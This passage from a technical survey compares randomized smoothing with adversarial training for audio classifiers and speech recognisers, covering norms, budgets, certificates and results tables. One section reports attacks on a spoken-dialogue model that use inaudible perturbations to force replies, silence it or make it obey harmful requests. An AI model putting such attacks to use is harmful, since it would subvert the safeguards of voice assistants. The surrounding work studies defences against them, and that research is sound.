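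The 49% may still be too high, because the spectrogram version's score under the L2 attack was still falling at 100 steps. It scored 62% after 20 steps, 58% after 30, 54% after 50 and 49% after 100. Under the L-infinity attack, its score had nearly stopped falling, at 72% after 70 steps and 71% after 100.

### Budget or training norm?

For adversarial training, Wu and colleagues used 10-step L-infinity attacks with the same limit of 0.002. They interpret the resulting model's drop from 71% to 65% as a sign that adversarial training does not carry over to other types of attack. That may be true, but the drop does not establish it, because the L2 attacker could choose from a strictly larger set of perturbations. The best L2 attack must therefore do at least as much damage to any model, however it was trained. The spectrogram purifier, which was trained without attacks, lost far more.

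The difference between the norms also depends on the number of attack steps. The adversarially trained model did 13 points worse under L2 than under L-infinity after 10 steps, but 6 points worse after 100. The gap shrank because the L2 attack had levelled off at 65% by step 50, while the L-infinity attack was still improving.

Separating the two causes would require a second model, trained on L2 attacks and tested on the same L2 attack. If it also scored about 65%, the budget would explain the drop, whereas a score well above that would mean the training norm mattered. Without that model, it is safe to conclude only that the L2 test widened waveform purification's lead over adversarial training from 13 points to 19, and that some unknown part of the increase comes from the attacker's larger budget.

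The adversarially trained classifier outperformed AudioPure in one test, scoring 92% to AudioPure's 86% against FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by querying the model.

### Seven recognisers

Plotting errors against the measured SNR of the perturbations removes any mismatch between the L-infinity and L2 budgets. Olivier and Raj (2022) did this for 100-step PGD under both norms, using seven speech recognisers on LibriSpeech. The order of robustness was nearly the same under both norms, except that an encoder-only Transformer did better relative to the other models under L-infinity than under L2. Its vulnerabilities may be more concentrated in time, though the study did not test this.

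The ranking depended much more on the kind of attack than on the norm. The genetic attack in the table below has an L-infinity limit and an average SNR of 20 dB. It has no access to gradients and instead evolves better perturbations from a random population. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes sound step by step.

| Model | Clean WER | WER under genetic attack | Carlini-Wagner success | SNR of the Carlini-Wagner attack |
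|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder and decoder | 5.0% | 25.5% | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, encoder only | 6.2% | 24.3% | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer, encoder and decoder | 4.1% | 21.6% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, encoder only | 5.9% | 20.6% | 100% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours of labelled speech | 6.3% | 13.2% | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 3.5% | 16.6% | 100% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 11.1% | 100% | 32 dB |

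The LSTMs are the weakest models under the genetic attack but the hardest to control with the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. Olivier and Raj also found LSTMs easier to attack than Transformers under PGD. They suspect that depth makes gradients less useful to PGD in some of these models. If so, part of the apparent robustness is a failure of the attack. When the norm and the attack algorithm change together, it is hard to tell which one changed the result.

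### Decibel labels that do not match

Olivier and Raj attacked undefended Whisper models under both norms. They set the L2 budgets by SNR, and the 35 dB attack raised the largest model's WER to 45.3%. For the L-infinity attacks, they set peak limits of 0.005 and 0.0015 and reported corresponding SNRs of 38 and 49 dB.

Those SNRs look too high. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, a perturbation with every sample at the limit has an SNR of 20 dB when the limit is 0.005 and 30 dB when it is 0.0015. A perturbation drawn uniformly at random within the limit gives only 25 and 35 dB. To reach the stated figures, either the average perturbation would have to be about an eighth of the limit, which is unusual for an attack that pushes samples towards the limit, or the speech would need an RMS level of about 0.4, which is far louder than ordinary recordings.

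The figures fit a comparison of peak amplitudes, the convention that Carlini and Wagner used. Speech at this level might peak at 0.4, which is 38 dB above 0.005 and 48.5 dB above 0.0015. If the figures were calculated this way, labelling the L-infinity attack 49 dB and the L2 attack 35 dB makes similar attacks look very different. On the ten-second clip, the L2 budget at 35 dB is 0.36, while a random point in the L-infinity box of radius 0.0015 has an L2 norm of 0.35 and a corner has an L2 norm of 0.6.

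Olivier and Raj's 2021 study of smoothed recognisers derives an L-infinity limit from a chosen SNR, but its formula lacks the factor $\sqrt d$. Taken literally, the formula would let an attacker at 35 dB SNR change every sample of the ten-second clip by 0.36, a perturbation 17 dB louder than the speech. No recogniser would keep a WER near 30% under that perturbation, so the experiments must have used a much smaller limit.

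With the factor restored, the limit would be 0.0009. The box defined by that limit fits inside the L2 ball for 35 dB, so an attack confined to the box can do no more damage than the best L2 attack labelled 35 dB. Anyone comparing the 2021 figures with the L2 results for Whisper should first check the released code to see which limit applied. The same group's 2022 comparison avoids the problem by using the formula only for L2 budgets and setting peak limits directly.

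### An L2 certificate in L-infinity terms

A smoothed classifier with a certified radius of $R$ is also safe against any perturbation with a peak below

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt d},$$

because the box with that half-width just fits inside the ball. At $\sigma=0.01$ with 10,000 unanimous draws, $R$ is 0.032. The peak guarantee is 0.00025 on the one-second clip and 0.00008 on the ten-second clip, or about eight and three steps of 16-bit audio.

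The per-sample guarantee shrinks as the recording gets longer. After about 69 seconds, it no longer covers changing every sample by one 16-bit step, the smallest change the file format can store.

The conversion is more useful for short clips with loud noise. AudioPure certified 40% of spoken digits at an L2 radius of 0.25, using noise at $\sigma=0.5$. Dividing that radius by 126.5 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.00198, so about 40% of the clips are certified at nearly the full radius of the L-infinity threat model in the table above. The 84% accuracy measured under attack came from a version with about a twentieth of the noise and is not certified at that radius.

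### Would another kind of noise do better?

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, but a distribution that suits the L-infinity norm is harder to find, as a simple classifier shows. Suppose the classifier averages all 16,000 samples of a noisy clip and outputs "go" if the average exceeds a threshold and "stop" otherwise. It outputs "stop" for 95% of noisy copies of a clean clip.

The average of 16,000 noisy samples varies only 1/126.5 as much as a single sample, but an attacker who adds 0.002 to every sample shifts the average by the full 0.002. To keep "stop" in the majority, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 0.154, which is 10 dB louder than the speech. Changing the noise distribution barely helps, because the average of many independent samples follows a bell curve whatever their distribution.

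A constant offset like this one would not affect a real speech model. But the same argument works for any pattern of plus and minus signs, and a proof based only on vote shares must cover a base model that responds to the worst pattern.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a general version. Their result covers the Lp norms with $p>2$, a family that approaches the L-infinity norm as $p$ grows. Let $\epsilon$ be the radius to be certified and $\gamma$ the gap between the scores of the top two classes. Any noise distribution that gives this guarantee for every base classifier must satisfy

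$$\mathbb E[\eta_i^2]=\Omega\!\left(d^{\,1-2/p}\,\epsilon^2\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

for 99% of the input's coordinates, where $\eta_i$ is the noise on coordinate $i$. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant multiple of". At $p=2$ the dimension drops out, which fits the Gaussian theorem. For L-infinity the noise variance has to grow in proportion to $d$, so the noise level grows with $\sqrt d$.

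For the one-second clip with $\epsilon=0.002$ and a gap of 0.5, the square root of the expression in brackets is 0.36. The formula for Gaussian noise gives 0.375 in the same case, with the top class at 75% and the runner-up at 25%. The close agreement is partly luck because the constant is unspecified, but both quantities scale with $\epsilon\sqrt d$.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that when noise is drawn independently for each coordinate, the certificate depends on the dimension in much the same way as with Gaussian noise, even for $p>2$. Gaussian noise is therefore essentially the best choice in terms of dimension. The paper also studies noise spread uniformly over a region around the input.

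These limits apply to what can be proved from a vote, so a smoothed model may still withstand L-infinity attacks in practice. AudioPure withstood L-infinity attacks of size 0.002 with noise at $\sigma\approx0.024$, less than a sixth of what the averaging classifier would need.

### Later replies

In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a problem with high-dimensional inputs under the L2 norm too. They write that Yang and colleagues and *Curse of Dimensionality* first identified it in 2020. They start from a 2021 bound under which the certified L2 radius falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

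The bound multiplies $5/\sqrt d$ by a radius that contains nearly all the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the bound is about $5\sigma$, which does not depend on $d$. The bound shrinks as $d$ grows when the total L2 norm of the noise is held fixed, as in Xia and colleagues' plot, where $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$. If the noise per sample stays the same, a longer recording gets a smaller L-infinity radius but not a smaller L2 radius.

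Their remedy splits an image into two smaller images by taking alternate pixels, smooths each with its own classifier and adds the vote shares. The certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{\,l})+\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{\,r})\Big),$$

where $p_A^{\,l}$ and $p_A^{\,r}$ are the top class's shares on the two halves. If both equal the share that the full image would have got, the radius is $\sqrt2$ times larger. In practice each half holds less information, so the shares may drop, and the method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

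The audio counterpart would send odd and even samples to separate classifiers. Each would receive a recording sampled at 8 kHz, in which sounds above 4 kHz, including much of an "s", appear at the wrong frequencies. Even a full gain of $\sqrt2$ is small compared with the factor of 126.5 lost in converting to L-infinity.

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, certify L-infinity robustness for image classifiers that adapt to each input over several noisy steps. An early step produces a mask that depends on the input, and their proof, based on differential privacy, covers the steps together. Masking helps because a peak-limited perturbation has a smaller maximum L2 norm when fewer coordinates count. If a mask kept a quarter of the audio samples, that maximum would halve.

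The measured gains are modest. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 percentage points over standard smoothing. On benchmarks built from CIFAR-10 and the face dataset CelebA, accuracy without a certificate rose by 1 to 15 points. A speech version could mask out pauses, but a typical sentence has too few of them to recover much of the loss.

Researchers still publish L-infinity radii for smoothed models. Lin and colleagues did so in 2026 using Yang and colleagues' method, although they noted that their own theory assumes Gaussian noise and directly supports only L2. The approximation error that makes their L2 certificates doubtful also affects their L-infinity radii.

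### Limits based on hearing

Both norms stand in for what a listener would notice, and neither does it well. A limit based on hearing would compare the perturbation with the masking threshold of the recording itself. If $P_\delta(t,f)$ is the perturbation's power in frame $t$ at frequency $f$, and $\theta_x(t,f)$ is the masking threshold there, the rule is

$$P_\delta(t,f)\le\theta_x(t,f)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ and } f .$$

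The set of inaudible perturbations is different for each recording. If masking hides anything at least 20 dB below the speech while someone is talking, the attacker could use an L2 norm of up to 0.63 on the one-second clip, two and a half times the budget in the AudioPure test. During a pause, the attacker could add almost nothing inaudibly. Both an L2 ball and an L-infinity box therefore exclude some inaudible perturbations and include some audible ones.

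An L2 certificate covers an L-infinity attack only if its ball contains every perturbation the L-infinity limit permits. In the example, that takes a radius of 0.63, which requires noise at $\sigma\ge0.165$ even if all 100,000 draws agree. That noise is about 10 dB louder than the speech. Most of the ball would consist of perturbations that any listener would hear.

Some attacks are designed around human hearing instead of a norm. The Kenansville attack deletes the parts of the sound with the least power, on the theory that people rely on them less than machines do. Olivier and Raj (2022) found that it had little effect on the recognisers they tested when the SNR was above 20 dB, and that the change was easy to hear when the SNR was lower. Audibility also depends on the attacker's goal. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, report that an attack meant to silence a recogniser's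 output is harder to hear if it only has to suppress part of the transcript.

Perturbations with similar SNRs can differ in how audible they are. The masking attack by Qin and colleagues begins like a Carlini-Wagner attack, then replaces the penalty on the L2 norm with one based on a model of hearing. When Olivier and Raj ran both attacks on the same recognisers, the success rates were almost identical and the SNRs differed by at most 3 dB, but the masking attack's perturbations were harder to hear.

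## How does smoothing compare with adversarial training on equal budgets?

Several audio studies compare smoothing with adversarial training, its main alternative, but in each one the norm, the noise scale, the accuracy on clean recordings or the amount of computation also differed.

### How adversarial training works on audio

The trainer attacks each recording in a batch using the model's current weights, usually with seven to ten steps of PGD, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked recordings. Old perturbations lose their effect as the weights change, so the trainer has to compute new ones for every batch.

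Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. By that count, ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven times the computation of normal training. The slowdown in practice can be smaller. Shamsaie and Modarressi report that adversarial training took 3.4 times as long as normal training for their spoken-dialogue model.

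Adversarial training takes even more computation for speech recognisers, as Olivier and Raj note. The Whisper attacks described earlier took about two minutes for 200 steps, so a ten-step attack would take about six seconds. LibriSpeech has 960 hours of training speech in about 280,000 recordings. Attacking each recording once, one at a time, would take one GPU nearly 20 days, and training a recogniser normally requires many passes through the data.

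Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) report in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* that full adversarial training also has trouble converging on recognisers. They therefore took a recogniser trained on clean speech and fine-tuned it on attacked speech with a learning rate ten times lower.

Speaker classifiers have the same problem at large budgets. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), PGD training did not converge when the L-infinity limit was above 0.01. Training on attacks with a single large step takes less compute, but the resulting scores can be misleading. A model trained on single-step attacks at a limit of 0.1 scored 96.1% on those attacks but 46.4% on clean recordings, because it had learned to recognise the attack and had become worse at recognising speakers. It scored 37.5% under a multi-step attack with the same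 limit.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, trained a classifier of 251 speakers on ten-step L-infinity attacks with a limit of 0.002. Its accuracy under a 100-step version of the attack rose from 0% to 54%, while its accuracy on clean recordings fell from 99.1% to 95.7%. Under the Kenansville attack, which deletes the quietest parts of the sound, accuracy was 0.03% with or without the training. Some protection carried over to the L2 norm, where the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a perturbation almost nine times as large as it did without adversarial training.

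Smoothing also needs some training, because recognisers trained on clean LibriSpeech recordings are hardly robust to noise. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) notes this and therefore adds Gaussian noise when training its recogniser. Adding a random noise vector to each clip takes almost no computation, and the same noise-trained model can be used against attacks of any size or norm.

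### A Conformer recogniser under L-infinity attacks

Joshi and colleagues attacked a Conformer, a Transformer with added convolution layers, on the first 100 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set. For each recording, they chose a target sentence of similar length and used PGD to try to make the model output it, computing gradients through the whole defended system. They compared added noise at $\sigma=0.001$ with several defences that build on it. One adds a denoiser trained on precomputed attacks, and others fine-tune the recogniser, the denoiser or both on seven-step attacks generated during training.

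The table gives the WER against the speaker's true words, except in the last column, which gives it against the attacker's sentence. A high WER in that column is good for the defender.

| Defence | Clean | Limit 0.001, 7 steps | Limit 0.01, 7 steps | Limit 0.01, 500 steps | Against attacker's sentence, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 25.9% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Noise | 4.7% | 10.5% | 65.7% | 101.4% | 16.4% |
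| Noise and denoiser | 5.0% | 5.9% | 40.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Noise, recogniser fine-tuned on attacks | 4.7% | 5.9% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Noise and denoiser, both networks fine-tuned | 5.2% | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Noise and denoiser, only denoiser fine-tuned | 5.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

At a limit of 0.01, noise alone gave no protection, while adversarial fine-tuning helped a great deal. But the noise was very weak. At $\sigma=0.001$ it is 34 dB below speech with an RMS level of 0.05, while a perturbation at the 0.01 limit in every sample is only 14 dB below the speech. The noise raised the clean WER by barely a tenth of a point, so there was room to add more. In 2021, Olivier and Raj's noise-trained DeepSpeech2 with voting lost no accuracy on clean speech at ten times this noise scale.

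Stronger noise would probably have changed the result only at the smaller L-infinity limit. In the 2021 speaker tests, smoothing needed a noise scale about ten times the limit. If recognisers behave similarly, a limit of 0.001 would require $\sigma=0.01$, which they can tolerate, but a limit of 0.01 would require $\sigma=0.1$. Noise at that scale is 6 dB louder than the speech and would hide many of the words.

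Each of the stronger defences also included the noise, so the 40.4% is the result of adversarial fine-tuning and noise combined. The noise probably contributed little at this limit, but Joshi and colleagues did not report results for the fine-tuned model without it. They also don't describe voting over several noisy copies. Judging by Olivier and Raj's results, voting would have improved the transcripts of clean recordings more than those of attacked ones.

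The seven-step columns make every defence look stronger than it is. The fine-tuned models were trained on seven-step attacks, and raising the number of steps to 500 increased the fine-tuned recogniser's WER from 40.4% to 68.8%. The seven-step attacks also never came close to producing the attacker's sentence, so those columns show the side effects of failed targeted attacks, and an untargeted attack could do more harm.

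The defence that fine-tuned only the denoiser did best by far at 500 steps, but it did worse than ordinary adversarial training on another task. Wu and colleagues rebuilt the defence for spoken digits with a perturbation limit of 0.002. It classified 90% of clean clips correctly and 41% after a 70-step attack, compared with 100% and 72% for ordinary adversarial training. The fine-tuning lasted only 1,000 steps, after 30 rounds of training on precomputed attacks, and a longer run might have helped.

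### Certified and tested accuracy on spoken digits

At an L2 size of about 0.25, Wu and colleagues certified 39% of spoken digits with a smoothed, noise-trained classifier and 40% with AudioPure. Their adversarially trained classifier kept 65% accuracy under a 100-step attack of nearly the same size. This gap doesn't show that adversarial training is more robust, because the first two figures are certified accuracy and the third is accuracy under one particular attack.

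Certified accuracy is a lower bound, so apart from a small statistical error, no attack of that size can push the noise-trained smoothed classifier below 39%. Its certified accuracy at radius zero, which is close to its accuracy with no attack, was 49%, so its accuracy under the best possible attack lies between about 39% and 49%. For AudioPure the range is about 40% to 45%.

The 65% is an upper bound on adversarial training's true accuracy, because a different attack might find perturbations that PGD missed. PGD had levelled off by 50 steps, which makes a value in the sixties plausible, but the experiment does not rule out one well below 65%. Adversarial training is better at this size if its true accuracy is above about 49%, and smoothing is better if it is below 39%.

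The adversarially trained classifier labelled every clean clip correctly, while the smoothed classifiers got about half of them wrong, largely because their noise was several times stronger than a radius of 0.25 requires. Few designers would accept that many errors in exchange for provable robustness.

When both defences are measured by accuracy under attack instead of by proofs, the order reverses. AudioPure, with much weaker noise, kept 84% accuracy and beat the adversarially trained model, though that model was trained only on L-infinity attacks. But the adversarially trained model is much faster to use. On the same graphics processor, AudioPure's default setting took 1.02 seconds for a one-second clip, compared with 0.10 seconds for a classifier with no purifier.

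### A spoken-dialogue model in 2026

Shamsaie and Modarressi ran the most recent of these comparisons, on a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Their attacker hides the perturbation under the masking threshold of the speech and tries to force a chosen reply, keep the model silent for ten seconds, or make it comply with harmful requests.

The method they propose adds noise only during training. Some of it goes into the codec's latent vectors and some into the waveform, where the masking threshold sets its shape. The training loss is the usual one plus a penalty:

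$$L_{\text{usual}}+4\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{noisy}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions, here the model's predictions for the clean and the noisy input. In use, the model then runs without noise or voting. The certificate described earlier applies to a separate version.

| Defence | Chosen reply forced | Model silenced | Harmful request obeyed | Clean WER | Clean speech quality |
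|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 7.4% | 3.91 |
| Input smoothing | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 3.62 |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 8.9% | 3.70 |
| Their method | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 3.82 |

Adversarial training beats input smoothing in every column, including the two for clean speech, so different clean accuracy cannot explain its lead. The gap in forced replies is 9.5 points, give or take about 4, which is too large to be chance. That range comes from 95% intervals of ±2.8 points for smoothing and ±2.5 for adversarial training, which reflect only the choice of test recordings. A second training run could give somewhat different models.

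Shamsaie and Modarressi ran all the rival defences themselves, but they report more tuning for their own method than for the others. Its rate of forced replies was 21.5%, 14.2% and 8.3% at noise scales of 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25, and at the lowest scale it was no better than adversarial training. They report a single result for each rival and do not state the noise scale for input smoothing or the training budget for adversarial training. A better choice of either might narrow the gap.

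The threat model also suits their method, whose training noise follows the same masking threshold that limits the attacker, while input smoothing spreads its noise evenly. The noise shape matters, since removing the masking-shaped noise raised the rate of forced replies from 8.3% to 14.9%. Even that weakened version did better than adversarial training. The results are good evidence for training with noise and a consistency penalty, but they provide little evidence about adding noise when the model is in use.

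Their method also trains faster than adversarial training, taking 1.4 times as long as ordinary training rather than 3.4 times. Their run used 32 H100 GPUs for about five days, or about 160 GPU-days, so adversarial training would need about 390 at these ratios.

### Speaker recognition

The 2021 speaker study reports the largest lead for smoothing. Its classifier had to identify 40 speakers from 1,283 test recordings. The smoothed version trained on noise of varying strength, then added noise at $\sigma=0.2$ during testing, which is 12 dB louder than speech at the level of the example clips. It used one noisy copy of each recording because more copies brought no improvement.

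The study's summary compares smoothing, which reaches 98.0% accuracy on clean recordings, with an adversarially trained model that reaches 75.5%. The second model is less accurate because of the perturbation budget used in training. A larger budget, like a larger noise scale, increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. The study also includes models trained with smaller budgets, which allow a fairer comparison.

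| Defence | Clean | L-infinity attack, 0.001 | L-infinity attack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.0001 | 98.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma=0.2$ | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

Among the models with similar clean accuracy, smoothing leads by 7 points at a limit of 0.001 and by 78 points at 0.01. No plausible mismatch in clean accuracy would close the 78-point gap, but a stronger attack might. The main tests apparently used only seven attack steps. With 50 or 100 steps, the accuracy of smoothing combined with a vocoder fell from about 95% to between 70% and 78%. The study does not report results at these higher step counts for smoothing alone.

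There is also no sign that the attacker averaged gradients over noise draws. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier study for the same omission. They describe it as testing noise, an autoencoder and a generative network against four white-box attacks, which fits the study discussed here. In their own tests, noise kept 81% accuracy against 100-step attacks computed without the defence, but they judged noise ineffective once the attacker averaged gradients.

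That result does not settle the matter for smoothing either. Chen and colleagues added noise to a pre-trained speaker model without retraining it, whereas the 2021 study had fine-tuned the whole network on loud noise. Their noise was also weak enough that the model kept 89% accuracy on clean recordings without retraining. They did not compare noise with adversarial training on the same model, because the model in that test was not a neural network that PGD training could improve. Finding out whether noise-trained smoothing beats adversarial training for speaker identification would require testing a noise-trained model under a fully converged attack, and neither group reports such a test.

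### Training a smoothed model on attacks

A designer can combine the defences by adversarially training the base model of a smoothed classifier. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite the work that introduced this for images, by Salman, Li and colleagues in 2019. Ordinary noise training teaches the base model to classify random noisy copies of each clip. The combined method first moves the clip in the direction that does most damage to the smoothed model, then trains on noisy copies of the moved clip:

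$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_\theta\big(y\mid x+\delta+\varepsilon_i\big)\right].$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the base model gives to the correct label, and $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_m$ are Gaussian noise draws. For each batch the trainer does the following:

1. Draw $m$ noise vectors for each clip.
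2. Run a few steps of L2 PGD to find one perturbation $\delta$ that lowers the average probability of the correct label over all $m$ noisy copies.
3. Update the weights to raise that average on the perturbed copies.

The gain comes from moving the nearest part of the decision boundary farther from the clip. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies $1.5\sigma$ from the clip. Then 93.3% of noisy copies fall on the correct side, and the certified radius is $1.5\sigma$. If training moves the boundary out to $2\sigma$, that share rises to 97.7% and the radius to $2\sigma$. Training with noise alone does less to move the nearest boundary, because random noise seldom points straight at it.

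Unlike ordinary adversarial training, smoothing gives a certificate that remains valid even if the training attacks are weak, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base model. Weak attacks may still reduce the certified radius.

Combining smoothing with adversarial training requires extra compute, mainly during training. With four noise draws and ten PGD steps, each update needs 40 passes for the attack and four for the weights, compared with 11 for ordinary adversarial training and one for noise training. At inference, the model needs as many noisy copies of each input as any other smoothed classifier.

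Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on audio. They trained their 251-speaker classifier on L-infinity attacks while adding random noise to every input, averaging over ten noise draws per attack step. They also tried their own feature-compression method, which clusters similar frames of a recording from a random starting point and replaces each cluster with its average. All attacks in the table except Kenansville use a limit of 0.002. FAKEBOB has no access to the model's weights.

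| Defence | Clean | 100-step PGD | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 85.6% | 0.03% |
| with random noise | 95.6% | 59.2% | 94.7% | 39.8% |
| with feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 39.9% |

The first two rows are the best-controlled comparison of this kind in these studies because they have nearly the same clean accuracy and the same training norm. Noise adds 5.4 points under PGD. With 2,887 test recordings, the uncertainty on that difference is about 2.6 points, so the gain is real but modest. Noise helps far more against Kenansville, perhaps because the random output disrupts an attack that works by querying the model.

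Unlike in Gaussian smoothing, the strength of the noise varies with the loudness of each recording. Chen and colleagues also did not compute certificates or train against L2 attacks. Their table therefore supports the general idea of combining the two defences, but no audio study here measures how Salman and colleagues' method affects the certified radius.

The measured advantage of feature compression depended on attack strength. Chen and colleagues later tuned the attack on 1,000 of the recordings, varying the number of steps, the step size and the number of random draws. Accuracy dropped from 85.5% to 60.6% for the combined defence and from 53.8% to 47.0% for adversarial training alone, which reduced the advantage from 32 points to 14. The strongest attack on the combined defence used 275 draws in each of 100 steps, or 27,500 passes per recording, compared with 100 passes for adversarial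 training alone.

### A fair test for a one-second command classifier

A team choosing between the defences for a classifier of one-second voice commands first needs a threat model that applies to both. One option is an L2 budget of 0.112 on waveforms with samples between −1 and 1. If the team scales every clip to an RMS level of 0.05, a perturbation of that size is always at 35 dB SNR. Testing at a second budget of 0.25, or 28 dB, would show how quickly each defence fails as the attack grows.

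Adversarial training should use L2 attacks, since the test will use them. Both defences should start from the same network and the same recordings. The team can then vary the attack budget used in adversarial training, for instance 0.05, 0.112 and 0.25, and the noise scale used in smoothing, with separate noise training at each scale.

A sweep of $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.1 covers weak noise that may work in practice and loud noise that can certify the budget. The table assumes 10,000 draws and $\alpha=0.001$. The last column gives the lower bound on the vote share that a clip needs for a certified radius of 0.112.

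| $\sigma$ | Speech level relative to noise | Vote share required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +14 dB | out of reach |
| 0.02 | +8 dB | out of reach |
| 0.04 | +2 dB | 99.7% |
| 0.07 | −3 dB | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | −6 dB | 86.9% |

The first two settings can still compete on tested accuracy. The best noise scale for proving robustness will probably be larger than the best one for surviving attacks, so the team may need to report two smoothed models.

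The team should compare versions of each defence that make about the same number of mistakes on clean commands. It could allow each defence up to two percentage points more clean error than the undefended model and choose the most robust version within that limit. It has to make this choice on validation clips, not the test clips, because picking the best of many settings on the test clips would give an unfair advantage to whichever defence had more settings.

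Both defences then need to be tested with attacks that take them fully into account. Giving both the same number of attack steps is not enough, as the tuning by Chen and colleagues shows. The team should double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and try several step sizes and random starting points. For the smoothed model, it should also double the number of noise draws per gradient until accuracy stops falling. It should count a clip as broken if any of these attacks succeeds. The smoothed model's final check should use fresh noise and the number of votes that the product will use, and count abstentions as errors.

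Certified and tested accuracy should be reported in separate columns. The smoothed model has both, and its true accuracy under the best attack lies between them. The adversarially trained model has only a tested accuracy, which is an upper bound on its true accuracy. If the smoothed model's certified accuracy is higher than the adversarially trained model's tested accuracy, smoothing is better on those clips, and no future attack can change that, apart from the small chance of error in the certificates. Otherwise, the ranking depends on the attacks being close to the strongest possible, as it does for the spoken-digit results, where the smoothed model's certified accuracy is 40% and the adversarially trained model's tested accuracy is 65%.

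Adversarial training and smoothing add computation at different stages. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about 11 passes per clip in training and one in use. Smoothing takes one pass per clip in training, perhaps 100 for each prediction in use and 10,100 for each certificate. Speech Commands has 85,511 training clips, so over 30 epochs the extra attack steps come to about 26 million forward-backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one, that equals the computation for smoothing about 780,000 commands with 100 votes each. A device that handles fewer commands over its lifetime would use less computation in total with smoothing, though each prediction would take more.

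The number of test clips limits how small a difference the team can detect. Many audio studies attack only 100 clips because strong attacks are slow. If 65 of 100 clips survive, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to 74%. The 2021 speaker study used the rule of thumb that an error rate is reliable only if it is based on at least 30 errors. By that rule, the study's 1,283 recordings were enough to measure error rates down to 2.3%, while 100 clips are enough only for rates of 30% or more.

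The team should test both defences on the same clips and look at those where the results differ. Suppose that, out of 100 clips, the smoothed model withstands the attack on 12 where the adversarially trained model fails, and the reverse happens on 5. The smoothed model leads by seven points, but if the defences were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. With 1,000 clips and a split of 120 to 50, chance would be an implausible explanation.

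For a speech recogniser, the team should calculate the confidence interval for the WER by resampling whole recordings, because errors cluster within sentences. It should also train each defence at least three times from different random starting points, because a confidence interval over test clips doesn't measure how much of a lead came from one lucky training run.
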